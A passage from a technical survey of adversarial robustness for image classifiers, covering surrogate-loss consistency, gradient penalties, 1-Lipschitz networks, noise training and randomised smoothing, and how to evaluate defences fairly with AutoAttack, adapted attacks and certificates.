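A small budget does not always make the adversarial Bayes classifier unique. Frank cites a distribution for which it is not unique at any ε above zero, even though the ordinary best classifier is unique. The examples are all one-dimensional, and nobody has a general method for checking uniqueness in higher dimensions, including for images. Frank also leaves open problems with more than two classes.

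#### How fast the robust risk falls

Consistency concerns only the limit, so a loss can be consistent and still require an extremely small surrogate risk before the robust risk improves. Frank's 2025 paper bounds the rate. Let η\* be the probability of label +1 at a point after the attacker's best shift of the data, and suppose that η\* always differs from ½ by at least a. If C_min(½ − a), the lowest average loss when +1 has probability ½ − a, is below φ(0), then

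R(f) − inf R ≤ 2.62 · ( R_φ(f) − inf R_φ ) / ( φ(0) − C_min(½ − a) ).

The constant is (3 + √5)/2, rounded. For the hinge loss, the denominator is 2a. Suppose the label +1 has probability ¼ on one interval and ¾ on another, and the intervals are at least 2ε apart. The best attack then leaves the data unchanged, so a = ¼. The excess robust risk is at most 5.2 times the excess hinge risk and at most 20 times the excess logistic risk. If a loss meets the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed, its bound is finite even when a = 0, so the bound applies to all distributions.

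The bound for convex losses requires the shifted data to satisfy Massart's condition, which can fail even when the original data satisfy it. An attack can move inputs with clear but opposite labels to the same point and make both labels equally likely there. Except when the robust risk is zero, it is an open question which properties of the original data guarantee the condition after the shift.

Frank also proved a bound for convex losses that requires only uniqueness. It depends on how much of the shifted data has η\* close to ½, and it is very weak in practice. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1.4 apart, and with ε = 0.2, the bound guarantees a robust risk within 0.1 of the minimum only if the excess hinge risk is below about 0.00001. Frank attributes one factor of 6 in the formula to the method of proof. It is not known whether any of these bounds is the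 best possible.

### The exact maximum

These theorems do not directly cover gradient penalties, Lipschitz limits or injected noise, because those methods minimize something other than the worst-case surrogate risk. Even for adversarial training, the theorems assume unlimited data and an exact inner maximum, but PGD may not find the worst change to the input.

A consistent loss doesn't help when PGD fails to find the worst-case point. In the ball example, let the score be −ρ at the centre and ρ everywhere else, and train with the ρ-margin loss. The score is flat away from the centre, so PGD has no gradient to follow and will almost never reach the centre. The risk measured with PGD is then ½, which is the minimum. With the true maximum, both the surrogate risk and the robust risk are 1.

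## What each method is known to minimise

Gradient penalties, Lipschitz limits and injected noise each replace the worst-case loss with an objective Q that is easier to compute. A theorem can show that Q approximates the robust risk R, that Q bounds R from above, or that minimising Q also minimises R.

A bound limits the robust risk of whichever network training produces, but it doesn't show that this network is close to the best. An approximation leads to a good minimiser only if one error limit holds for every classifier that training could choose. If the approximation Q is always within t of the robust risk R, the minimiser of Q has a robust risk within 2t of the lowest possible, because Q and R differ by at most t at each of the two minimisers.

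### The gradient penalty as total variation

To first order, training on one-step attacks adds the gradient penalty ε E[‖∇L(x)‖\*] to the ordinary loss. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) interprets this penalty as total variation, a quantity from image denoising. The total variation of a function is its gradient norm integrated over the input space. For a function of one variable, it is the sum of the sizes of all its rises and falls.

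If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, then E[L(x)] + Kε bounds the worst-case loss at any ε. With the average gradient in place of K, it is only an estimate. Finlay and colleagues therefore also penalised the largest gradient in each batch, but this can also be far below K. The steepest slope they found in the scores of one undefended CIFAR-10 network was 13.7, while the layer products for their networks ranged from 10¹² to 10²³, so the true constants could lie anywhere in between.

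The penalty applies only at the training images, although Finlay, Calder and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018) that the gradient should be evaluated over the entire input space.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1, and ε = 0.5. Predicting the sign of x gives a robust risk of zero. Now consider a score with four flat stretches, joined by short, steep ramps:

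- −10 to the left of −0.7
- +10 between −0.7 and 0
- −10 between 0 and 0.7
- +10 to the right of 0.7

The score is flat at both inputs, so the penalty is zero, and the average logistic loss is about 0.00005. But an attack can move +1 to 0.6 and −1 to −0.6, where both predictions are wrong, so the robust risk is 1. Replacing 10 with larger and larger numbers drives the objective to zero, its lowest possible value, while the robust risk stays at 1. The gradient penalty is therefore not consistent at a fixed budget. The failure remains when each input is spread over a short interval, so it doesn't depend on having only two inputs.

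FGSM fails here too, because the gradient is zero. PGD with random starts does better, since one start in five lands beyond a sign change. The true total variation of the score would also reveal the problem, since it is 60 for this score and 20 for one that rises once from −10 to +10.

The usual justification for the penalty is that its error is of order ε² for small ε. This holds for any one smooth network, but the size of the error depends on the network. However small ε is, some score changes sign ε/2 away from the inputs. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, accordingly note that the earlier asymptotic results do not relate the minimisers of the two problems.

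If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C in magnitude, the first-order estimate is wrong by at most ½Cε² when perturbations are measured in the Euclidean norm. Among networks that meet this limit, the one that minimises the penalised loss has a worst-case surrogate risk within Cε² of the lowest. An ordinary gradient penalty does not enforce the limit. For a convex surrogate, a low worst-case surrogate risk also does not guarantee a low robust risk.

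### An exact penalty on the boundary

For two classes and the 0-1 loss, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, found an exact penalty:

R(f) = P( f is wrong at x ) + ε Per(f).

Per(f) is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the region with the other label, divided by ε. It is called a nonlocal perimeter because it measures how much data lies in a strip along the decision boundary, rather than the boundary itself. In the flat-score example, the ordinary error is zero and the perimeter is 1/0.5 = 2, so the robust risk is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

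The identity only separates inputs that are already misclassified from those that an attack can cause to be misclassified, but it leads to a useful relaxation. The labels are 0 and 1, and the classifier may return any number u(x) between them. Bungert and colleagues minimise the average worst-case value of |u(x + δ) − y|, which is convex in u. This relaxed risk equals the average robust risk of the classifiers obtained by thresholding u at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so thresholding a solution u at a suitable level gives a classifier with the lowest robust risk.

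This also explains the ball example from the previous section, where scores of ±1/n drove the hinge loss to its minimum but had a robust risk of 1. On this scale the scores become ½ ± 1/(2n), and only thresholds in a band of width 1/n around ½ give the bad classifier. Every other threshold gives a constant prediction, with the optimal risk of ½. The problem therefore comes from cutting the original scores at exactly zero, and a slightly different threshold would fix it. The relaxation still requires the worst-case search, and it is convex in the function u, not in a network's parameters.

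Bungert and Stinson proved that as ε shrinks, the nonlocal perimeter approaches the size of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. Under certain conditions on the data, the most robust classifiers approach the ordinary best classifier with the smallest weighted boundary size. According to *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), there is essentially only one ordinary best classifier if the difference between the weighted class densities is smooth and has a non-zero slope wherever it equals zero.

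The total-variation interpretation works well in this setting. For the two normally distributed classes from the previous section, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, a boundary at 0 gives an ordinary error of 15.9%. The density at the boundary is 0.242, so the estimated robust risk is 0.159 + 0.242ε. This gives 18.3% at ε = 0.1, against a true value of 18.4%, and 28.0% at ε = 0.5, against a true value of 30.9%. Bungert and Stinson's theorem requires the density to stay above some positive level throughout a bounded region, which rules out the empty gaps where the flat score changes sign.

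### The signed distance

Bao and colleagues used the fact that a linear score with weights of length 1 fails under attack exactly when its margin is at most ε. The same test works for every two-class classifier if the score measures the distance to the decision boundary.

For a score f with Lipschitz constant 1 in the norm that measures the attack, let M(f) be the probability that y f(x) ≤ ε. Computing M requires no search around x, but its lowest value over all such scores equals the lowest robust risk of any classifier, apart from ties.

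1. If y f(x) is above ε, no change of size ε can bring the score to zero. So R(f) ≤ M(f).
2. For any classifier c, define the signed distance d(x) as the distance from x to the nearest region with the other label. Give it a plus sign where c predicts +1 and a minus sign where c predicts −1.
3. This function has Lipschitz constant 1. For two inputs with the same label, that follows from the triangle inequality. If the labels differ, the line between the inputs crosses the boundary, so their two distances add up to no more than its length.
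4. If c is right at x under every change of size up to ε, the other region is at least ε away, so y d(x) ≥ ε.
5. M(d) can therefore exceed R(c) only by the probability that an input lies at a distance of exactly ε.

If the data have a density, such ties have probability zero. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof of step 3. In the flat-score example, the signed distance is only 0.3 at +1, so M counts that input as an error.

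In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) used this construction to argue that 1-Lipschitz networks are not less expressive as classifiers. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. When f is the signed distance to the boundary, the certificate |f(x)| is exact, and the step −f(x)∇f(x) reaches the boundary.

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) extends the construction to several classes. The predicted class gets the distance to the boundary as its score and every other class gets zero. The difference between any two scores then has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certificate is again exact. This exactness requires a separate constant for each pair of classes. The formula M/(√2 L), which uses a single constant for the whole network, would give a radius √2 times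 too small.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows a similar result for the maximum norm. For any set of distinct binary vectors, each given one of two labels, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies them all correctly with a certified radius of ½. No larger radius is possible in general, because such vectors are only one unit apart.

### What a convex loss gives up

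The signed-distance result concerns the 0-1 error with a margin, which gradient methods cannot minimise. A ramp loss that is 1 for margins up to ε and falls linearly to 0 at ε + ρ approximates this error. A 1-Lipschitz score that minimises the ramp loss has a robust risk at budget ε no higher than the lowest robust risk at budget ε + ρ. But the ramp loss is hard to optimise, for the same reason as the ρ-margin loss.

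Convex losses are easier to optimise and still give a bound. If φ decreases, every input with a margin of at most ε has a loss of at least φ(ε), so for a 1-Lipschitz score

R(f) ≤ E[φ(y f(x))] / φ(ε).

With the logistic loss and ε = 0.5, the denominator is 0.474, so an average loss of 0.05 guarantees a robust risk of at most 10.5%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 makes the loss easier to reduce but also lowers the denominator to 0.0067.

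When the classes are well separated, minimising the average hinge loss max(0, m − y f(x)) over 1-Lipschitz scores f also minimises the robust risk. If m is greater than ε and the classes are at least 2m apart, some 1-Lipschitz score has zero loss, and the robust risk of any 1-Lipschitz score is at most its average loss divided by m − ε. With m = 1 and ε = 0.5, an average loss of 0.02 means a robust risk of at most 4%.

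Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because a 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded region cannot reduce it to zero. Béthune and colleagues showed that its minimiser exists but need not have the lowest error. At a high temperature, the loss is nearly linear in the score, so training maximises the average of y f(x). Training this way can fail badly even when the classes do not overlap.

For example, suppose 100 inputs lie one unit apart on a line and alternate between the classes, with the +1 class weighted very slightly towards the left. The 1-Lipschitz score with the highest average y f(x) falls steadily from left to right, so it changes sign at most once and misclassifies at least about 49% of the inputs. A zigzag score with a margin of ½ at every input is also 1-Lipschitz and makes no errors. Béthune and colleagues proved that the error in this limit can come arbitrarily close to one half. In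 practice they could avoid the problem by tuning the temperature or the hinge margin, and a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Two more losses come from the network itself. A network of fixed size cannot represent every 1-Lipschitz function. If it can approximate the best signed distance to within t at every input, then, apart from ties, the lowest M it can reach is at most the robust risk of the same classifier at budget ε + t. Approximation theorems guarantee a small t for suitable architectures with one output, which is enough for two classes. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has proved an equivalent result for several outputs.

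A loose Lipschitz bound makes training enforce robustness to larger changes than intended. Suppose the layer product is 1 but the true constant is never above ¼, as in the earlier example with two diagonal layers. A margin above ε then protects against changes of size 4ε. Training for ε = 0.5 therefore in effect requires robustness to changes of size 2, which may reduce accuracy.

### An attacker with an average budget

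Many methods add a multiple of the Lipschitz constant to the loss instead of fixing it. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, identified the problem that this solves. Consider every distribution that an attacker can reach by moving the inputs an average distance of at most r. This set is a ball in the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If the loss is convex in the input, the highest average loss over this set is exactly

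E[L(x)] + r Lip(L),

where Lip(L) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For other losses, including those of most neural networks, the formula is an upper bound, and Cranko and colleagues also limit how loose it can be.

The attacker here has a limit r on the average distance it moves inputs, so it can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few very far. It can also move every input by at most r. With r = ε, the penalised loss is therefore an upper bound on the usual worst-case loss, but the two losses can have different minimisers.

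Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and ε = 0.5.

| Input | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | +1 | 40% |
| (−10, −1) | −1 | 40% |
| (−10, 1) | +1 | 10% |
| (10, −1) | −1 | 10% |

The sign of the second coordinate classifies every input correctly, at a distance of 1 from the boundary, so its robust risk is zero. The sign of the first coordinate misclassifies a fifth of the inputs but keeps the rest at a distance of 10, so its robust risk is 20%. An attacker with an average budget of 0.5 can push half of the inputs across the second-coordinate boundary but only 5% across the first-coordinate boundary. The total error is then 50% for the second-coordinate classifier and 25% for the first-coordinate classifier, which reverses their ranking.

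The same reversal happens with a Lipschitz penalty. Take as the objective the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)) plus 0.5 times the score's Lipschitz constant. The objective is 0.5 when the score is the second coordinate and 0.45 when it is a tenth of the first. The best score brings the objective down to about 0.41 but still misclassifies the same fifth of the inputs, while any score that classifies every input correctly gives at least 0.45. Exact adversarial training would avoid this, since using twice the second coordinate as the score brings the worst-case hinge loss to zero. A penalty weight below 0.4 would also fix this example, but the recommended weight is ε, and the theory gives no rule for choosing a smaller one.

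In a simulation, Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random kernel classifiers, which are weighted sums of smooth bumps centred on MNIST images, and found that the penalised loss was close to the loss under PGD. These classifiers are much smoother than typical neural networks, and the simulation compared the values of the two losses, not their minimisers.

### Noise in the input

Training on noisy images is ordinary classification with a different input distribution. It minimises the average loss over the noise, not the worst-case loss. Its link to the robust risk depends on how the network makes predictions after training.

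Suppose first that the network draws noise once per prediction. The attacker chooses a change before the draw and tries to raise the probability of an error. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that if no allowed change moves the distribution of labels by more than t in total variation distance (which is unrelated to the total variation of a function), then

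risk under attack ≤ ordinary risk + t.

For Gaussian noise on the input, t is again 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. The reported clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is above 82%, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 0.5.

The noisy classifier's risk under attack is at least its ordinary risk and, by this bound, at most t higher. Minimising its ordinary risk therefore brings its risk under attack within t of the lowest that any classifier with the same noise can reach. Training with a convex loss such as the logistic loss is enough, because convex losses are consistent in ordinary classification. However, the comparison covers only classifiers with that noise, and the best of them may be much worse than the best deterministic classifier.

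When the ordinary risk is small, a second bound in the same paper is often better. If the Rényi divergence of order λ between the label distributions is at most D, the risk under attack is at most (e^D × ordinary risk)^((λ−1)/λ). An older bound by Pinot and colleagues limits the gap between the two risks to

1 − e^(−D) E[e^(−H)],

where H is the entropy of the predicted label at x. It does not shrink to zero with the budget: even at ε = 0, where there is no gap, the bound is positive unless the predictions are certain.

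The two inputs at −1 and +1 show how these bounds compare. With σ = ε = 0.5 and the boundary at 0, the noisy classifier errs 2.3% of the time without an attack and 15.9% under the worst one. The bounds on the risk under attack are:

- total variation: 40.6%
- Rényi divergence, with the best λ: 21.6%
- entropy, with D = 0.5: 47.9%

Noise training also detects the flat score that the gradient penalty missed, because that score is wrong on 25% of noisy inputs.

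Randomised smoothing instead returns the most frequent label under noise. Its certificates bound the smoothed classifier's robust risk, apart from a small chance of sampling error. In this example, the certified radius at each input is 1, so the robust risk at ε = 0.5 is zero. The certificates don't show that the smoothed classifier is the best available, and noise training doesn't aim to certify as many inputs as possible at a large radius. Training lowers the average error, whereas an input is certified at radius ε if the correct label's probability under noise is above Φ(ε/σ).

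Suppose ε = σ, so the threshold is 84.1%. Under noise, one network gives the correct label 90% of the time at every input, while another is always right on 92% of inputs and always wrong on the other 8%. The second has the lower noisy error, 8% compared with 10%, but its smoothed version has a robust risk of at least 8%, compared with zero for the first. The smoothed classifier's robust risk is at most the noisy error divided by Φ(−ε/σ), so at ε = σ a noisy error of 2.3% guarantees a robust risk of at most about 14%.

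Noise on the weights provides no comparable bound by itself, as the earlier linear example showed.

### Convex losses without the worst case

Bao and colleagues described the question as open without separating convex losses from others. For convex losses, a simple version of the ball example rules out a general guarantee. It keeps the same data, in which both labels are equally likely everywhere, and uses the score x₁/n, where x₁ is the first coordinate.

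No convex loss can average less than φ(0) on these data, and the score's average loss approaches this value as n grows, even with Gaussian noise added to the input. The score's gradient and Lipschitz constant are proportional to 1/n, so a penalty on either vanishes too. But almost every input has points within ε on both sides of the decision boundary, so the robust risk is 1, compared with ½ for a constant prediction. Smoothing doesn't help, because it leaves a linear classifier unchanged.

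Data like these are unusual, and a guarantee could still hold for more realistic distributions. The consistency results published since 2021, including the bounds by Frank, concern losses that contain an exact worst case. No paper seems to have directly proved consistency for a gradient penalty, a Lipschitz limit or noise training. The table lists what the theorems and examples above imply for two classes.

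| Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty at the data | Approximates the worst-case loss of a fixed smooth network as ε shrinks | Bounding or minimising the robust risk at a fixed ε | Whether training on real images avoids scores like the flat one |
| All 1-Lipschitz scores, error "margin at most ε" | Bounds the robust risk and has the same minimum, apart from ties | – | How close trainable networks come to the minimum |
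| 1-Lipschitz scores, convex loss | Bounds the robust risk; the hinge loss has the right minimiser for well-separated classes | Consistency for all data | Which overlapping classes allow consistency |
| Lipschitz penalty with weight ε | Bounds the worst-case loss; exact for an average budget if the loss is convex in the input | Sharing a minimiser with the robust risk | How loose the bound is for trained networks |
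| Input noise, one draw per prediction | Risk under attack within t of the best with the same noise | – | How far that is from the best classifier of any kind on images |
| Input noise, smoothed prediction | Certificates bound the robust risk | Consistency of noise training with a convex loss for all data | Which data allow consistency |
| Weight noise alone | – | Determining the distance to the boundary | Whether it helps when combined with a limit on the weights |

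## Testing and comparing the trained classifiers

A proof about a training objective does not measure how robust a particular network is, so researchers also have to test the networks they train. A fair test of several methods has five steps.

1. Fix the norm and the budget ε before training, and use them for every network.
2. Measure accuracy on the clean test images, and compare it with that of an ordinary network of the same architecture.
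3. Run AutoAttack to get an empirical robust accuracy.
4. Design further attacks for the particular defence, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.
5. If the method provides certificates, compute certified accuracy for the same norm and budget.

True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, because a correctly classified image with a certificate is robust, and at most the empirical accuracy, because a robust image survives every attack. For one small network on RobustBench, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 32.24% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. That leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided, though clean accuracy is just 44.73%. For BRONet, the gap was 22 points at the largest radius tested. A wide gap can come from a weak attack or a loose certificate, and it's impossible to tell which from the two figures alone.

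The accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy must be measured on the same classifier. With randomised smoothing, the attack therefore has to target the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The certified accuracy is a statistical lower limit in this case, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The choice of test images also affects measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and its accuracies were about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.9 points.

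### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. The paper's replacement, APGD, starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After halving the step, it restarts from the best point so far.

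The cross-entropy fails when scores are very large. With scores of (5, 3, 1) and the first class correct, the loss is 0.143 and has a usable gradient. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD can't move. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

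DLR = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

It equals −0.5 for both sets of scores, and becomes positive once the label is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- APGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, with 100 steps for each of nine classes. This version needs at least four classes.
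- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

On 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm, the best standard version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. APGD with the same loss reduced it only slightly further, to 54.00%, but APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%, so the loss mattered more than the step size. Of more than 50 classifiers tested with AutoAttack, 13 had accuracy more than ten percentage points below their published figures. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

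Accuracy measured with PGD alone can be far too high. Mehouachi and Jabari measured 51.31% accuracy for lp-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 50-step PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Their ImageNet comparison used only PGD, so its accuracies are probably too high as well.

PGD can overestimate robustness even for networks trained without any defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 4/255. PGD left 6.26% accuracy, which fell to 0.10% when they also aimed the attack at the second most likely class. With only five steps of PGD, a network trained with excessive weight decay had 7.11% accuracy, against 0.12% for one without regularisation. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with weight decay was also below 0.1%.

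### Adapted attacks and gradient masking

A fixed suite of attacks can miss weaknesses that a defence creates. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on giving attackers unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. One of their techniques handles components without a useful derivative by running them normally on the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation when backpropagating.

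This technique changed the top of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and replaces activations close to their mean with the mean. It appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which Bunzel ranks first. Under the adapted attack, its robust accuracy is 73.10%, slightly lower than the original network's. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker used changes computed on the network that entry was built from.

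Rakin and colleagues checked PNI for five warning signs. In each one, an attack does worse than it should, for example by causing fewer errors with many steps than with one. Such an attack is probably stuck. The table shows where each family of methods is most at risk.

| Family | How gradients can mislead | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | The loss is flat near the image but steep further away | Random sampling or changes made for another network cause errors that PGD misses |
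| One-step training | The loss rises and falls again within the budget | A longer single step succeeds less often than a shorter one |
| Lipschitz limit | Large scores can remove the cross-entropy gradient if the constant is large | Dividing the scores by a constant makes PGD more successful |
| Noise | The gradient changes with every draw | An attack without gradients beats PGD |

Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed FGSM network showed the second pattern, and WCA the last. The ImageNet gradient penalty passed its transfer test, but other methods that shape gradients have failed. For example, RobustBench lists a network trained so that its Jacobian resembles natural images, with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Lipschitz networks are easier to check because certified accuracy limits how much masking could hide. As Popovic and colleagues found with PNI, the absence of all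 five signs does not rule out masking.

### Attacking random classifiers

If a network draws noise for each prediction, the attacker wants a change that does harm on average over the noise. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against random defences, relies on the identity

∇E[L(x, noise)] = E[∇L(x, noise)].

At every step, the attacker draws the noise n times, computes a gradient for each draw and follows the average.

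The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 over the noise. The sign is right 54% of the time with a single draw, 69% with an average over 25 draws, and 98% with an average over 400. Attacks in the maximum norm use only the sign, so with a few draws the direction may be little better than random for many pixels.

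No fixed number of draws is enough for every defence. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested a network that applies random image transformations, using ten ImageNet classes and a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 89.0% on clean images, 70.8% under ordinary expectation over transformation, and 6.3% under their own attack. Their attack averaged the class scores over the draws before computing the loss, used the gap between the scores as the loss, gave more weight to gradients through skip connections, and added momentum, which averages gradients across steps. Without momentum, the other three changes left accuracy at 51%, so the attack needed all four. It also took more than 1,000 steps for accuracy to level off. A tester should therefore increase both the draws and the steps until accuracy stops falling.

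AutoAttack with ten draws per gradient was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving 85.5% accuracy. One reason is that it usually stops at the first misclassification, which may have happened by chance.

For the same reason, a single random error must not count as a successful attack. Suppose a network labels an image correctly in 95% of draws, and the attack doesn't change that rate. If the tester checks the label after each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, the same as for 100 checks of the unaltered image.

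*Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) presents a defence that cleans each image with a long random process before classifying it, and defines the classifier by its average scores over that randomness. When scores were averaged over about 10 runs, the predicted labels of many images changed between evaluations, but with about 150 runs they were consistently correct. Attacks typically use only 10 to 30 runs. A majority vote has the same problem. With two possible labels and a 0.6 probability of drawing the correct one, the vote is wrong 25% of the time over 11 draws and 0.6% of the time over 151.

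If the deployed network draws noise only once, the relevant figure is its average accuracy on the final altered images over fresh noise draws. Sitawarin and colleagues used ten independent runs. They acknowledge that some attackers could keep trying until the network makes one error. Testing against such attackers requires a different attack, and clean accuracy should then also count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly on all of the same number of attempts.

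### What makes a comparison unfair

A radius is hard to interpret without its norm. LipNeXt's certificates at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantee robustness to only about a twelfth of the usual 8/255 budget in the maximum norm. Smaller mismatches also occur, and RobustBench marks several entries that used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

Extra data can matter more than the training method. RobustBench lists two versions of a 2020 method with the same architecture. The version trained with additional real images has 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% clean accuracy, while the version trained without them has 57.14% and 85.29%. The table's "extra data" column misses some such differences. The leading model is marked as using no extra data, although according to a note it was trained with 300 million synthetic images.

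Model size has a similar effect. A method that used 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50% with a small residual network, 63.38% with a wide one and 66.10% with a deeper and wider one. A new penalty tested on a large network can therefore score higher than adversarial training tested on a small network without being the better method.

Clean accuracy also needs a baseline, such as an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. Compared with such networks, the robust networks in Bunzel's survey lose an average of 3.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (at the Euclidean budget of 0.5), 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

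Finally, testers should count the computation each prediction takes. RobustBench restricts its main comparison to networks without randomness or an optimisation loop, because defences with these features often only hinder gradient attacks. Its maintainers don't apply this criticism to methods with provable guarantees, such as smoothing.

### Costs, guarantees and the current yardstick

The table compares typical versions of each method on CIFAR-10. It lists the approximate number of gradient computations per training update, which is one for ordinary training. Results are empirical accuracies at 8/255 in the maximum norm for methods without a guarantee, and certified accuracies at the Euclidean radius shown for the others.

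| Method | Training cost | Network runs per image | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained network, RobustBench | One per attack step, plus one | 1 | None | 73.71% |
| Seven-step adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 1 | None | 44.04% |
| One-step training, ResNet-18 | At least 2 | 1 | None | 50.45% |
| Gradient penalty, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1 | None | 39.60% |
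| Weight noise (PNI), ResNet-18 | 9 | 1, with random output | None | 13.7% |
| 1-Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) with generated images | 1, plus updates that keep weights orthogonal | 1 | Deterministic, apart from rounding | 81.7% at 0.14 |
| Smoothing with noise training | 1 | 100 for a label, 100,000 for a certificate | Fails with probability at most 0.1% per image | 43% at 0.5 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | One per noise draw at each attack step, plus the update | As above | As above | 58% at 0.5 |

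The one-step result comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). The paper's basic method collapsed in about half of its runs, but none of four runs with a safeguard collapsed. A multi-step method in the same benchmark was still more accurate, but took several times as much compute to train.

The leading network also has 93.68% clean accuracy and still ranked first in the June 2026 comparison in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gradient penalty's 51.58% is above the 46.69% average of the 30 models in Bunzel's survey, though its network is also large.

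Among the curvature penalties, RobustBench lists local linearity regularisation at 52.84% with a wide network and CURE at 38.50% with a ResNet-18. All these results are well below the leading network's, but that network was trained with 300 million synthetic images that the others didn't use, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the training objective.

### Do certificates provide security?

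Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make deployed models secure. A certificate concerns only the input the classifier receives, and it doesn't guarantee that the label is right or that nobody has altered the input.

An altered image can also have a certificate. Suppose a classifier returns the sign of x, and an attacker moves a clean input from 0.2 to −0.8. The new label is wrong, but its certified radius is 0.8. The attacker moved the input by 1, which is more than that radius. If the attacker's budget were 0.8, the certificate would prove that the clean input had the same label as the altered one. Zargarbashi and colleagues use certificates this way, checking a region around the received input that must contain the clean one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether real attackers keep to the assumed norm and budget.

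Cullen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. A certificate for small pixel changes usually does not cover rotations or shifts, and it covers a much smaller radius if the attacker uses a different norm. Users also can't interpret a radius of 2, say, without knowing whether other images in their data lie that close. Researchers can exclude wrong predictions from published certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a user doesn't know the correct label of a new image.

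Their more controversial claim is that certificates can help an attacker by revealing distances within which no adversarial example exists. Knowing these distances can speed up a search, but it does not create new adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This advice matters most when the attacker can see only the network's outputs, because an attacker with full access to the network could compute the certificates anyway.

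They consider two other replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences, which they call security theatre, but they give no measurements of how often this happens. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists. They answer that specialists also need to know the limits, and that non-specialists will rely on what specialists report.

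Their practical proposals are easier to accept. They ask researchers to report memory, computing time and how well the work can run in parallel, since smoothing needs many runs but these can be split among machines. An existing competition compares verification tools on common hardware, but it covers neither smoothing nor Lipschitz networks.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed ProxC, a method that replaces most smoothing certificates with a quick test that is allowed a limited number of mistakes.

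1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images like those that the classifier will receive, and compute the full smoothing certificate for each.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold that sufficiently few images without a certificate would pass.
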